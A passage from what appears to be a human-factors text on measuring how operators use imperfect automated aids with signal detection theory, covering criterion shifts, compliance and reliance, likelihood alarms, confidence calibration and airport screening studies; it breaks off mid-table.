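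The difference in workload may matter more than the difference in training. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had no other task, could look at each sample for as long as they liked, and relied on the aid too little. Skitka's students were busy with a tracking task and followed most of their aid's wrong directives. To predict the errors of busy pilots, an analyst should therefore measure aided performance under a realistic workload, even if only students are available as participants.

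## Telling lost discrimination from a shifted criterion

The size of a shortfall from the benchmark is weak evidence of its cause. An operator can fall short by examining the evidence less well, moving the criterion too little or too far, accepting some of the aid's answers outright, or applying a different standard from one trial to the next. Two comparisons rule out some of these causes, and further data on how the operator reached each answer can often distinguish the rest.

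### Two comparisons in a fixed order

The analyst first checks sensitivity by comparing the operator's d' after alarms and after silence with their unaided d'. If neither is lower, the operator reads the evidence about as well as without the aid, and the analyst can go on to the criterion. Otherwise, the criterion figures are not yet safe to interpret, because most things that lower d' also distort c.

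A statistically nonsignificant difference does not show that d' is unchanged. In the running example, with 2,000 unaided and 2,000 aided cases, the difference between unaided d' and d' after an alarm has a standard error of about 0.18. The analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.5 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With 100 cases of each kind, the drop would have to be about 2.3 to give the same 80% chance, which is more than the operator's entire sensitivity. The analyst should therefore decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and report whether the confidence interval excludes it.

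The unaided baseline must also cover the same kind of cases as the aided score. Suppose the operator's evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the aid's, as in the earlier example of shared mistakes, and the operator never sees the aid's output. On the cases where the hidden aid would have sounded an alarm, this operator detects about 86% of the signals and gives false alarms on about 49% of the noise cases. That is a d' of 1.1, even though the operator's overall unaided d' is still 2. Comparing aided d' after an alarm with the overall figure would lead to a false diagnosis of lost discrimination, so the analyst needs the separate baselines described earlier.

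The second comparison is the shift ratio, k. A k near 1 with d' intact means the operator is using the aid about as well as possible. It helps to calculate k separately for alarms and silence, measuring each shift from the unaided criterion, because an operator may respond fully to one output and ignore the other.

### What each cause does to the counts

The next table shows what the operator in the running example, who has an unaided d' of 2 and no bias, would do after an alarm under five descriptions of their behaviour.

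| Behaviour after an alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges as if there were no aid | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Moves the criterion to −0.63 | 95% | 36% | 2.0 | −0.63 |
| Examines the evidence less well, same criterion | 71% | 29% | 1.1 | 0 |
| Accepts 60% of alarms outright, judges the rest normally | 94% | 66% | 1.1 | −0.97 |
| Criterion averages −0.63 but wavers | 87% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.45 |

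Only the pure shift leaves d' unchanged. In the last row, the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the evidence. This widens both curves and so divides d' and c by √(1 + 1²), or about 1.41. The operator therefore seems to discriminate less well, and to trust the aid less, than they do on average.

The fourth row is the main trap. An operator who accepts 60% of alarms without weighing the evidence says yes on all of those trials. On the other 40%, the usual rates apply:

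hit rate = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.841 = 0.94

false alarm rate = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.159 = 0.66

The z values are 1.53 and 0.42, so d' is 1.1 and c is −0.97. This operator still has a d' of 2 whenever they judge the evidence, but an analyst who relied only on the calculated values would report that the alarm had almost halved the operator's sensitivity, and might recommend a clearer display.

Two other operators would produce exactly the same rates. One looks hastily at every case, which lowers d' to 1.1, and also shifts the criterion to −0.97. The other discriminates as well as before, but has a criterion that varies around a mean of −1.77 with a standard deviation of 1.5. No analysis of yes-or-no counts from a single level of difficulty can distinguish these three operators, however many trials there are.

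The two cases need different help. If the operator defers to the aid on 60% of trials, whether it gives an alarm or stays silent, the overall error rate is 10.4%, compared with 6.7% for copying the aid every time. This operator would make fewer errors by deferring more, and a better display would help only on the 40% of trials where they don't defer.

A slow change in the criterion over a session lowers the measured d', just as a wavering criterion does. Suppose the operator's criterion after an alarm is −1.5 in the first half of a session and 0 in the second, perhaps because the aid made an obvious mistake between them. Each half gives a d' of 2, but the combined counts give 1.58. Such a change is easy to check for by calculating the rates separately for early and late trials, and for trials just after an error by the aid.

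### Data that separate the causes

The most direct test is to vary the difficulty of the cases, as Bartlett and McCarley recommend. The table shows the share of the aid's false alarms that each kind of operator would accept as the cases become clearer, assuming that their behaviour stays the same and that a hasty look always reduces sensitivity by the same proportion.

| Unaided d' on these cases | Criterion fixed at −0.63 | Accepts 60% outright | Hasty look or wavering criterion |
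|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 66% | 66% |
| 4 | 9% | 61% | 45% |
| 6 | 1% | 60% | 25% |

The deferring operator accepts at least 60% of alarms, even when they are plainly wrong. It is therefore worth including a few very easy cases on which the aid errs in any study. Such cases do not distinguish a hasty look from a varying criterion, and people may defer less once they notice that the cases have become easy.

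Response times add information that the answers lack. Someone who accepts an alarm without looking should answer quickly, whether the case is hard or easy. *Automated decision aids* (2023) used response times to study an air traffic conflict task with aids that were 75% or 95% reliable. When the advice was wrong, correct answers were slower than matched answers given without an aid. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until it reaches a threshold, to test whether the aid's advice only influenced that process or counted directly as evidence for an answer. The 75% aid's advice mostly just influenced the process. The 95% aid's advice counted directly as evidence, and counted more for people who said they trusted the aid more.

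Response times can also show that a diagnosis based on d' is wrong. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, and one had a perfect aid. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms on the 40 normal trials. The fourth had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

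With the aid prone to false alarms, students agreed with 93% of the correct alarms and 35% of the false ones. Those rates give a d' of about 1.9 after an alarm, compared with an average of 3.0 for the unaided group. (Averaging rates over a group understates d' somewhat, and each group had only eight students.) The lower d' suggests a loss of sensitivity. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to correct alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for unaided students on the matching trials. Dixon and colleagues infer that they agreed only after double-checking the gauge rather than accepting alarms without looking, so telling them to check more carefully would have been the wrong advice.

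Records of what the operator inspected are better still, if the task allows them. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*, students saw a blurred image for one second and could then give up two points to see it for three more seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. This design shows directly when people seek more evidence. In a control room, the equivalent might be a log of which screens the operator opened before acknowledging an alarm.

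When the raw data are always on display, eye tracking can replace a log. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while flying a simulated drone with either kind of faulty aid. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the raw data and away from their other tasks. Never looking at the data is strong evidence that an operator is deferring to the aid. Looking at the data is weaker evidence that the operator isn't deferring, since people can look at a gauge without using what it shows.

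Confidence ratings are most useful here if the analyst asks operators to rate the strength of the raw evidence separately from their final answer. An operator who looked at the evidence and then deferred to the aid will give ratings that separate signal from noise with a d' near 2, even though their final answers give a d' of 1.1. An operator whose criterion wavers will do the same if they use the rating scale steadily. An operator who did not look has nothing to base a rating on. However, asking for a rating may make people look when they otherwise would not.

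A missing response may also reflect a lapse of attention. If the operator presses a button only to report signals, the analyst will count such a lapse as a no. Giesbrecht points out that vigilance studies that depend on reports of a target cannot separate these lapses from real changes in sensitivity or criterion. Requiring a button press for no as well as for yes removes much of the ambiguity.

### The 2017 experiments under the procedure

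Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments are a good test case because they avoid several rival explanations. The computer drew the aid's evidence at random, separately from the image, so there was no reason to expect the aid and the participants to err on the same cases. The true colour of every image was known, and equal variances are more plausible when people choose between two colours than when they search for a target.

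The published results do not include d' after each output, so only the second comparison is directly possible. In Experiment 1, the criterion moved by 1.26 between the aid's two answers. The optimal movement, found by adding the reported gaps between the observed and optimal criteria, was 2.66, so k was 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.52 for Experiment 2 and 0.45 for Experiment 3.

Pooled sensitivity offers an indirect check on the missing comparison. If participants with an unaided d' of about 2 had kept that sensitivity and moved the criterion by 1.26, their pooled d' would have been about 2.9, but it was about 2.5. Pure deference, in which an operator accepts 39% of the aid's answers outright and otherwise ignores it, would produce the same criterion movement but a pooled d' of 2.3, which is lower than observed.

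Several accounts lying between these two would fit both figures.

| Account | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Poorer examination | d' of about 1.6 after each output, instead of 2 |
| Deference and shifting together | Defers on 26% of trials, moves the criterion 0.26 each way on the rest |
| Wavering criterion | Averages 0.79 each way, with a standard deviation of 0.75 |
| Differences between people | Half ignore the aid and half use it perfectly, giving an average d' of 2.6 and an average movement of 1.3 |

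Bartlett and McCarley's model fits could not detect whether participants examined the stimuli less carefully with the aid, because every model assumed that they kept their unaided sensitivity. Less careful examination seems less likely here than in a cockpit, since participants had no second task and no time limit, though some may have made less effort once the aid had given an answer.

Each participant saw only about seven aid errors in 100 aided trials, or three or four after each answer, which is far too few to tell whether a particular person deferred, wavered or shifted. Averaging over the hundred or so participants would reduce the random error, but not the bias from correcting extreme rates. In the earlier example of three false alarms and 47 correct ones, the log-linear estimates average about 1.75 when the true d' is 2. Simple averages of within-output d' would therefore show an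 apparent loss of sensitivity even if no one had lost any. A better test would be to fit a hierarchical model to the raw counts, letting d' differ between unaided trials and each of the aid's answers.

The best evidence for a mixed account comes from Tikhomirov and colleagues. Their mixture model, in which people switch at random between shifting a criterion and deferring to the aid, fitted better than the "sluggish" account, in which people always move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Separate groups did the easier and harder versions of the task. The groups differed in the mean readings according to the published abstract, but in the spread according to the 2022 preprint. Either difference would change d'.

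Given this result, a shift ratio of 0.47 could come from an operator who always gives the aid about half the weight it deserves, or from one who alternates between using it fully and ignoring it. An operator who used the best criterion on half the trials and ignored the aid on the other half would show a criterion of −0.55 after an alarm, for a k of 0.42, and a d' of 1.65. The low d' suggests that the analyst is looking at an average of two behaviours.

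### Compliance and reliance

An operator may respond differently to alarms than to silence. In the standard terms, introduced by Joachim Meyer, *compliance* is acting on an alarm as if the signal were present, and *reliance* is taking no action or precaution while the aid is silent. The two are equal in the running example. Under the contingent criterion model, compliance should depend only on the predictive value of alarms (how often they are right), and reliance only on the predictive value of silence.

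Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, measured both as movements from the unaided criterion:

compliance = c unaided − c after an alarm

reliance = c after silence − c unaided

The two shifts add up to the total criterion movement, so dividing each by its best value splits the shift ratio. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and in the aided blocks a red or green cue appeared before each image. The researchers varied one cue's predictive value between 75% and 95% while holding the other's at 90%.

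Compliance hardly changed with the accuracy of the green cue, as the model predicts, but reliance depended on the accuracy of the red cue. When only 75% of red cues were right, students showed no reliance, although the green cue was still right 90% of the time. For an operator with an unaided d' of 1, roughly the students' level, the optimal criterion shift after that green cue would have been 2.2. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same asymmetry in criteria and response times, but not in subjective confidence.

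Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students kept up the joystick task before any alarm or failure. Students with the aid prone to false alarms tracked worse than those with no aid, even though its silence was never wrong, evidently because they were watching the gauge when they had no need to. This measure reflects attention, whereas the one used by Wiczorek and colleagues reflects the criterion. An operator could stop watching the gauge during silence without demanding more evidence from what they did see, or could keep watching and demand much more. Studies that both report "reduced reliance" may therefore reflect different causes, and an analyst comparing them should check which quantity each one measured.

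The problem described above also affects criterion-based measures. The operator who accepts 60% of alarms outright would have a compliance score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the operator who weighs the evidence every time. It is safe to interpret the score as a criterion shift only after checking d'.

### Are the aid's false alarms worse than its misses?

Designers can usually trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, by moving an aid's threshold, so it matters which error does more damage to the way people use the aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do. They compared an aid prone to false alarms with one prone to misses. Both were wrong on the same number of trials and equally informative to an ideal operator. False alarms slowed responses to alarms and disrupted tracking while the aid was silent, whereas misses did not affect responses to alarms. Overall d' on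 the gauge task was 2.0 with the aid prone to false alarms and 2.6 with the one prone to misses.

Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments led them to nearly the opposite conclusion. When they lowered the alert's threshold, so that false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one, pilots complied less but detected conflicts more accurately and flew better. The results may differ because an aircraft's path becomes clearer as it approaches, so pilots who hesitated over a doubtful alert could learn more by waiting than the students watching the gauge could.

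Researchers also disagree about why false alarms sometimes do more harm. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms may be easier to notice, since they are obvious at once while a missed signal may go unseen. Stephen Rice and Jason McCarley tested this idea in 2011 with a simulated baggage screening task. The aid gave all its judgments as text messages, and feedback followed every trial, so its misses were as visible as its false alarms. False alarms still did more harm, though the gap narrowed when the aid worded them as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments. Rice and McCarley concluded that the two kinds of error differ in how much they stand out in people's minds, even when they are equally visible on the screen. Wiczorek and colleagues also found that false alarms did more harm when cues were equally visible and feedback followed every trial. Another explanation is that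 people dread missing something, so when they have any doubt about the aid, the first thing they stop trusting is the absence of an alarm.

Wiczorek and Meyer's re-checking experiment gives some support to this last explanation. With an aid whose alarms and silences were both right 80% of the time, students re-checked the silences more often than the alarms. With the aid prone to false alarms, they often re-checked both outputs when the task was described as cancer screening, but not when it was described as sorting tissue into two types. Wiczorek and Meyer urge caution, partly because they had expected re-checking with the other two aids to fall in the low-risk sorting version, and it did not.

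Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, tried to reproduce the asymmetry in simulated baggage screening. They also used points to make participants lenient, strict or neutral, to test whether people prefer an aid that shares their bias. Participants reported targets faster with the aid prone to misses, but neither accuracy nor response times showed any general difference between the two kinds of error. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology* cites research in which false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses, and recommends a lenient threshold for checking pills because a missed dispensing error could do far more harm than a needless check.

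Frequent false alarms can undermine trust in an aid's silence as well as in its alarms, but whether they do seems to depend on the workload, how serious a miss would be and whether waiting brings better information. Because the evidence does not support a general rule, a designer choosing a threshold should measure compliance and reliance at two or more settings in the actual task.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

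If d' has fallen because operators examine the evidence less, the remedy has to get them to examine it more. The analyst should look at workload first, since an operator with too much to do will reasonably skip checks on an aid that is usually right. Operators can also examine the case before they see the aid's answer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this order with simulated mammogram searches. People who searched first and then used the aid's marks to confirm their answer missed 21% of cancers, compared with 32% for people in another experiment who could call up the marks when they chose. False alarms did not increase.

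If operators look at the evidence and then defer anyway, making them look again will achieve little. The right remedy depends on whether the operators or the aid are better at the task. In Berger and colleagues' model, accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen results when the AI is less accurate. An organisation whose operators defer on most trials to a much better aid might do best to let the aid decide routine cases and spend the operators' time elsewhere. If the operators are the better judges, they need to see examples of the aid's mistakes, including obvious ones.

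Written rules about how much evidence justifies overriding an alarm may help steady a wavering criterion. Regular feedback may also help if the criterion wavers because the operator overreacts to the latest error. A more reliable solution is to have the operator rate the strength of the raw evidence and let software make the decision, using the best criterion for whether the aid sounded an alarm or stayed silent. If the ratings are steady and finely graded, this would also correct a criterion that moves too little, and would cut the error rate in the running example from 7.3% to 5.1% without any improvement in the operator's perception.

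When d' is intact and k is low, operators need a better idea of how much the aid's answer is worth. Changing the answer's format may not give them one. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley) found that format made no difference to how much people depended on the aid. Support aimed at the criterion itself has done better. In *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement in a multi-cue signal-identification task* (McCarley, Knight and Fletcher, 2024), people identifying military contacts had to combine several cues and allow for how common each type of contact was, and a decision aid improved both skills.

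When k is too high, the aim is to make operators demand more evidence before they agree. Interface design can have the opposite effect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that designs built around a recommendation led people to confirm a suspect on less evidence than other designs did, although overall accuracy was similar. Before changing the interface, the analyst should check the operator's incentives, since someone who would be blamed for a miss but not for a needless alert has good reason to follow alarms too readily.

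## Aids that report how likely a signal is

Changing what the aid reports can also improve an operator's criterion. A yes-or-no aid gives the same alarm whether the evidence is overwhelming or barely crosses the threshold, so the operator has to treat both cases alike. A likelihood alarm distinguishes them by dividing the aid's evidence into three or more levels, such as a red "danger" and an amber "warning", each with its own predictive value.

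### One criterion for each level

In the running example, the aid's evidence averages +1.5 for signals and −1.5 for noise, and the aid sounds an alarm when the evidence exceeds 0. Suppose the designer adds cutoffs at −1 and +1. Evidence above +1 now produces a strong alarm, and evidence between 0 and +1 produces a weak one. Similarly, evidence below −1 produces a strong "no signal" report, and evidence between −1 and 0 produces a weak one.

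A strong alarm occurs on 69.1% of signals (Φ(0.5)) and 0.6% of noise cases (Φ(−2.5)), so its likelihood ratio is about 111. A weak alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 4. The operator should use a separate criterion for each of the aid's four levels, calculated with the earlier formula for c*.

| Aid's output | Share of signals | Share of noise cases | How often the output is right | c* | Ideal operator agrees when it is wrong |
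|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 69.1% | 0.6% | 99% | −2.36 | 91% |
| Weak alarm | 24.2% | 6.1% | 80% | −0.69 | 38% |
| Weak silence | 6.1% | 24.2% | 80% | +0.69 | 38% |
| Strong silence | 0.6% | 69.1% | 99% | +2.36 | 91% |

The ideal operator follows 62% of false alarms with the yes-or-no version of this aid. The four-level version lowers this to 43%, because most false alarms are weak. It also reduces total error from 5.1% to 4.0% and raises pooled d' from 3.27 to 3.50. Fully pooling the aid's evidence with the operator's would reduce total error to 3.6%, so the four-level version achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible reduction in error.

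Grading helps because it identifies the cases where the aid is most often wrong. The weak outputs make up 30% of cases but contain 91% of the aid's errors. The operator's own evidence is most useful in these cases, but an operator who uses a single criterion of −1.32 for every alarm gives that evidence too little weight when the alarm is weak.

An operator could benefit from a graded aid without using four separate criteria. An operator who copied every strong output without looking at the case, and ignored every weak output and judged the case alone, would be wrong on 5.4% of cases. That is almost as good as perfect use of the yes-or-no aid, and the operator would have to examine fewer than a third of the cases. Grading would also help an operator who gives the aid too little weight. If the operator moved each of the four criteria only 48% as far as they should, the error rate would be 5.2%,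 compared with 7.3% for the same habit with a yes-or-no aid. But if the operator set the criterion at −0.63 after every alarm and +0.63 after every silence, regardless of the level, the error rate would stay at 7.3%.

The ideal error rate also depends on where the cuts are placed. Outer cuts at −0.5 and +0.5 would do about as well as cuts at −1 and +1. With cuts at −2 and +2, the ideal error rate would be 4.7%, because almost all the aid's errors and most of its correct answers would fall in the weak levels.

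### Deciding which alarms to check

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced graded "likelihood alarms" in 1988, in an experiment with only four participants that combined an alarm task with a tracking task. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm improved performance on the alarm task when the tracking was difficult but did not affect the tracking itself.

Ernesto Bustamante, who proposed the a-b model described earlier, studied the idea with larger samples. He separates the operator's work into two stages, deciding whether to investigate an alarm and then deciding how to respond to the findings. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) had 30 students fly a simulated aircraft while an alarm system monitored its engines on a separate screen. In each half-hour session the system gave 100 alarms, of which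 18 were true. In the binary version, all the alarms looked and sounded alike. The likelihood version gave 16 "danger" alarms, 14 of them true, and 84 "warning" alarms, only four of them true.

With the binary alarm, students looked into 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones. With the likelihood alarm, they looked into 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones. If we treat true alarms as the signal, those averages give a d' of 0.05 with the binary alarm and 1.45 with the likelihood alarm. The criterion was about −0.1 with both.

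This rise in d' came entirely from the aid's information, not from any improvement in the students' perception. The students saw only the alarm before deciding whether to look, so their own ability to tell a true alarm from a false one was presumably zero at either level. On that assumption, the rates imply that they looked into about 96% of the "danger" alarms and 25% of the "warning" alarms.

Under the scoring system, such a gain can come with missed malfunctions. With the binary alarm, a student who always read the engine data correctly would have scored highest by checking every alarm, earning 54 points. With the likelihood alarm, the same student would have scored highest by checking only the "danger" alarms, earning 110 points but missing four of the 18 malfunctions. A designer who considers those misses unacceptable has to change the payoffs or the alarm levels, since operators who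 follow the incentives will ignore weak alarms.

Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, reports d' and c directly, again from 30 students doing similar tasks. With the likelihood alarm, sensitivity was higher and the students did better at the second stage, correcting the faults. Response bias changed with workload.

How much a likelihood alarm helps depends on the base rate of faults. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, divided 40 students between two alarm types and two fault rates, and analysed the decision to acknowledge an alarm. When the probability of a malfunction was 10%, the likelihood alarm raised the accuracy score from 0.51 to 0.77. When it was 90%, both groups had an accuracy score of 0.50 and a bias score of 1.00, which means that they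 acknowledged practically every alarm of either kind. The alarm type had no effect on bias at either fault rate.

Grading signals by likelihood can also save attention without improving detection. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, summarise an earlier experiment by two of them in which people monitored containers at a simulated chemical plant while calculating orders for supplies. People with a binary alarm that was right 43% of the time responded to about 70% of its alarms. Those with a three-stage system responded to 99% of its alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and to 31% of its warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

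In another version of that experiment, people could open a picture that showed whether the container was faulty. Those with the binary alarm opened it for 92% of alarms, while those with the three-stage system opened it for 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions about the containers because they could check the picture, but the group with the three-stage system completed more orders. Measuring only d' on the alarm task would have missed this benefit.

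### More levels or a better threshold?

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested whether a fourth stage would help. They gave each of 44 students one of three systems, all with d' = 1.7, a 30% fault rate and the same first threshold. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The students could not inspect the containers, so they had only the alert to judge by. The estimates in the last three columns of the table assume that students responded at random within each level.

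| System | Responses to alerts | Misses per 100 cases | False alarms per 100 cases | Pooled d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 | 0.6 |
| Three-stage | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 13 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Four-stage | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings, 1 of 34 yellow warnings | 10 | 9 | 1.6 |

The study found significantly fewer wrong decisions with each added stage, mainly because false alarms fell. But Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that people with the four-stage system treated it almost as a binary one. They acted on the top two levels and ignored the lowest, so a binary alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

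According to signal detection theory, operators with no evidence of their own can't do better than give the same response every time the aid reports a given likelihood level, so a single well-placed threshold is enough for them. More levels help only when operators have other evidence to weigh against the aid's report, or must decide which cases to examine more closely.

The same Berlin laboratory later repeated the comparison with 60 students and added a stricter binary alarm, set at the four-stage system's middle threshold. When this alarm sounded, it was right 69% of the time. Everyone who used it responded to every alarm, and they had the highest d' and the fewest misses of the four groups, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems did. The four-stage system came second and again beat the lenient binary alarm, but the three-stage system's advantage was not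 significant this time. Designers may still be reluctant to choose the strict alarm, because they could be held responsible for the faults it misses.

### Studies that found no benefit

Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments also compared two-level and three-level alerts. In the first experiment, the third level made no difference to how well pilots detected conflicts, and their tracking was slightly worse with it. In the second experiment, the third level reduced pilots' sensitivity when tracking was difficult. Colcombe reports in a dissertation that three-stage alerts did not offset the harm that a lower alarm threshold did to pilots' other tasks.

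The likelihood alert in the first cockpit experiment gave pilots little more information than the binary alert. Its middle level covered 10 conflicts and 11 harmless aircraft, so it was almost uninformative. A full alert had a likelihood ratio of 3.3, compared with 2.7 for the binary alert, and the absence of an alert was about equally informative in both systems. The middle level also marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, which were also the hardest for pilots to judge. An ideal pilot would have gained very little from the added level, so the result is weak evidence about likelihood alarms that separate their levels better.

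*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) varied the cutoffs between a graded aid's answers. The task was to spot an abnormal shape among simulated cells, and 115 students worked alone, with a binary aid, or with one of three graded aids that could also give a neutral answer. All the aids had d' = 2. The three graded aids gave a definite answer on 82%, 64% and 47% of trials, and those answers were right 90%, 94% and 96% of the time, respectively. Aided students did better than unaided ones, but students with graded aids did not do significantly better than those with the binary aid, and none of the three graded aids clearly outperformed the others.

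That is about what the model predicts. An ideal operator with an unaided d' of 2 would reach 2.60 with the binary aid, about 2.70 with either of the first two graded aids and 2.58 with the third. With 23 students in each group, the experiment had little chance of detecting differences of 0.1.

The finding in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) is harder to dismiss, because the aid was 93% reliable and its graded evidence was useful. In three experiments with the dot-colour task, the aid gave its answer with a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal expression of confidence, with or without a visual display. Performance was similar with every format and matched some of the least efficient benchmark strategies. This agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which a graded aid helped no more than a binary one.

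Unlike the students monitoring containers, the participants in these experiments had evidence of their own. Responding to "danger" and ignoring "warning" is easy, but it is harder to work out how strong one's own evidence should be before overruling each level of the aid's report. None of the formats that Bartlett and McCarley tried made this noticeably easier.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) found that a likelihood alarm can even lead to lower sensitivity than a binary alarm. Graduate students searched images of subway baggage for weapons with an aid that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with only six participants at each reliability level. Each participant judged 100 images with a binary alarm and 100 with a likelihood alarm that had four messages, from "Danger" to "Safe". Sensitivity with the binary alarm rose with the aid's reliability, reaching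 about 2.8 at 90%. Sensitivity with the likelihood alarm was highest at 80% and fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the aid's own 2.56. The difference between the two alarms was significant only at 90%.

Zhou suggests that ambiguous messages add confusion when an aid is nearly always right, and recommends likelihood alarms only for less reliable aids. But the messages carried useful information. With the 90% aid, the two middle messages covered 16 of every 100 images and included six of the aid's ten expected errors. An ideal operator could have matched the binary alarm by ignoring the extra distinction, and would have done better by using it. So the loss must have come from how these participants used the messages, or from chance. With six people in a group, a few who misread the middle messages could account for much of it. The study had no unaided condition and did not report criteria, so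 it can't show whether people examined the images less well or set their criteria badly.

### Testing whether operators use the levels

To test whether an operator uses the levels, an analyst can extend the probit regression described earlier by giving each level its own criterion. The analyst then checks whether this model predicts the answers better than one with a single criterion for all alarms and another for all silences. The gap between the criteria for weak and strong alarms measures how much the operator uses the levels. In the running example the best gap is 1.66, and an operator who ignores the levels has a gap of zero. The ordinary shift ratio does not measure this, because an operator can move the criterion a long way after every alarm and still show no gap.

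An aid that reports several levels of likelihood leaves fewer cases at each level than a binary aid does. In 2,000 cases, half of them signals, the aid gives only about six strong false alarms, too few to estimate d' separately for that level. The analyst therefore has to assume that sensitivity is the same at every level, or use other participants' data to help estimate it.

Weak false alarms are more informative because an ideal operator accepts about 23 of 61 when shown the level, but about 38 when shown only "alarm". The analyst can test this difference directly by showing the level on a random half of trials and a plain yes or no on the rest. Random assignment also prevents cases that are hard for both the aid and people from distorting the comparison.

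It is best to analyze each person's responses separately. In the Berlin laboratory's later experiment, at least half of the 14 people with the four-stage system responded to nearly all of the amber warnings, and ten ignored most of the yellow ones. A group average would suggest a graded response to the amber warnings that many individuals did not make. People who treat the levels as two groups may be better served by a binary alarm with its threshold set where they divide the levels.

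### When the reported confidence is wrong

AI systems often give their confidence as a percentage. This percentage may not distinguish the system's right answers from its wrong ones, or it may be too high or too low.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls the first property metacognitive sensitivity and models it with signal detection theory. The model predicts that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An experiment with perceptual judgments confirmed the prediction. Likewise, in the running example, an ideal operator has an error rate of 4.0% with the four-level aid, which is 93% accurate, but 4.7% with a 94% accurate aid that gives only yes-or-no answers.

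*Learning to Trust* (2026) shows how the second failure differs from the first. For an online experiment, the researchers built four versions of an AI whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. In each version, an ideal observer could tell whether an answer was right 97% of the time. The best policy was to trust answers with confidence above 0.5 in the standard version, 0.75 in the overconfident version and 0.25 in the underconfident version. In the fourth version, low confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be right. A person who took the numbers at face value would therefore use them well only in the standard version.

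In the running example, suppose the aid reports 94% confidence for weak outputs that are right 80% of the time, and 99.99% for strong outputs that are right 99% of the time. An operator who believed these figures would move each criterion twice as far as they should, raising the error rate from 4.0% to 4.8%. If the aid instead reported 67% and 91%, the operator would move each criterion half as far as they should, and the error rate would be 5.1%. Both error rates are still no worse than the best possible with a yes-or-no aid. Larger distortions would raise the error rate further, to 6.1% if the aid called every output strong and to 8.9% if it swapped the strong and weak labels, which is worse than copying the aid.

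Miscalibration can also mislead the analyst. The operator who believed the inflated figures would have a shift ratio of 2, which looks like excessive trust, despite having weighed the reported evidence perfectly. Before blaming the operator, the analyst should calculate the best criteria twice, once from how often each level is actually right and once from the figures the aid reported.

An aid that is well calibrated in one setting can be miscalibrated in another with a different base rate. If only one case in a hundred contains a signal, the strong alarm in the running example is right 53% of the time instead of 99%, and the weak alarm 4% instead of 80%. Verbal labels have a similar problem. In Zhou's study, "Danger" was right about 69% of the time with the 70% aid and 89% of the time with the 90% aid. The likelihood ratios of 111 and 4 don't depend on the base rate, so an organisation can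 recalculate the percentages for its own base rate without changing the aid. It should then check them against a sample of local cases, since signals may also be harder or easier to detect in the new setting.

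## What the measures show in security screening and medical imaging

Explosives detection systems at airports draw a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain explosive material. At some airports, a screener then decides on screen whether the frame is correct. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested this arrangement with certified screeners in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022) and published enough detail to calculate d' and c after each output of the aid.

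### Bombs hidden in electronic devices

The analysis covered 98 screeners in three groups. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to answer "OK" or "NOT OK" to each of 384 images. Sixteen images contained a bomb built into an electronic device, such as a notebook computer, 32 contained a gun or knife, and 336 were harmless. One group had no aid and saw the devices in separate trays, another had the aid and saw the same trays, and the third had the aid but saw the devices inside packed bags. The aid drew a frame around 12 of the 16 bombs and also drew one in 34 of the harmless images, so it was right about whether an explosive was present in 90% of images. The screeners knew its hit and false alarm rates.

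| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
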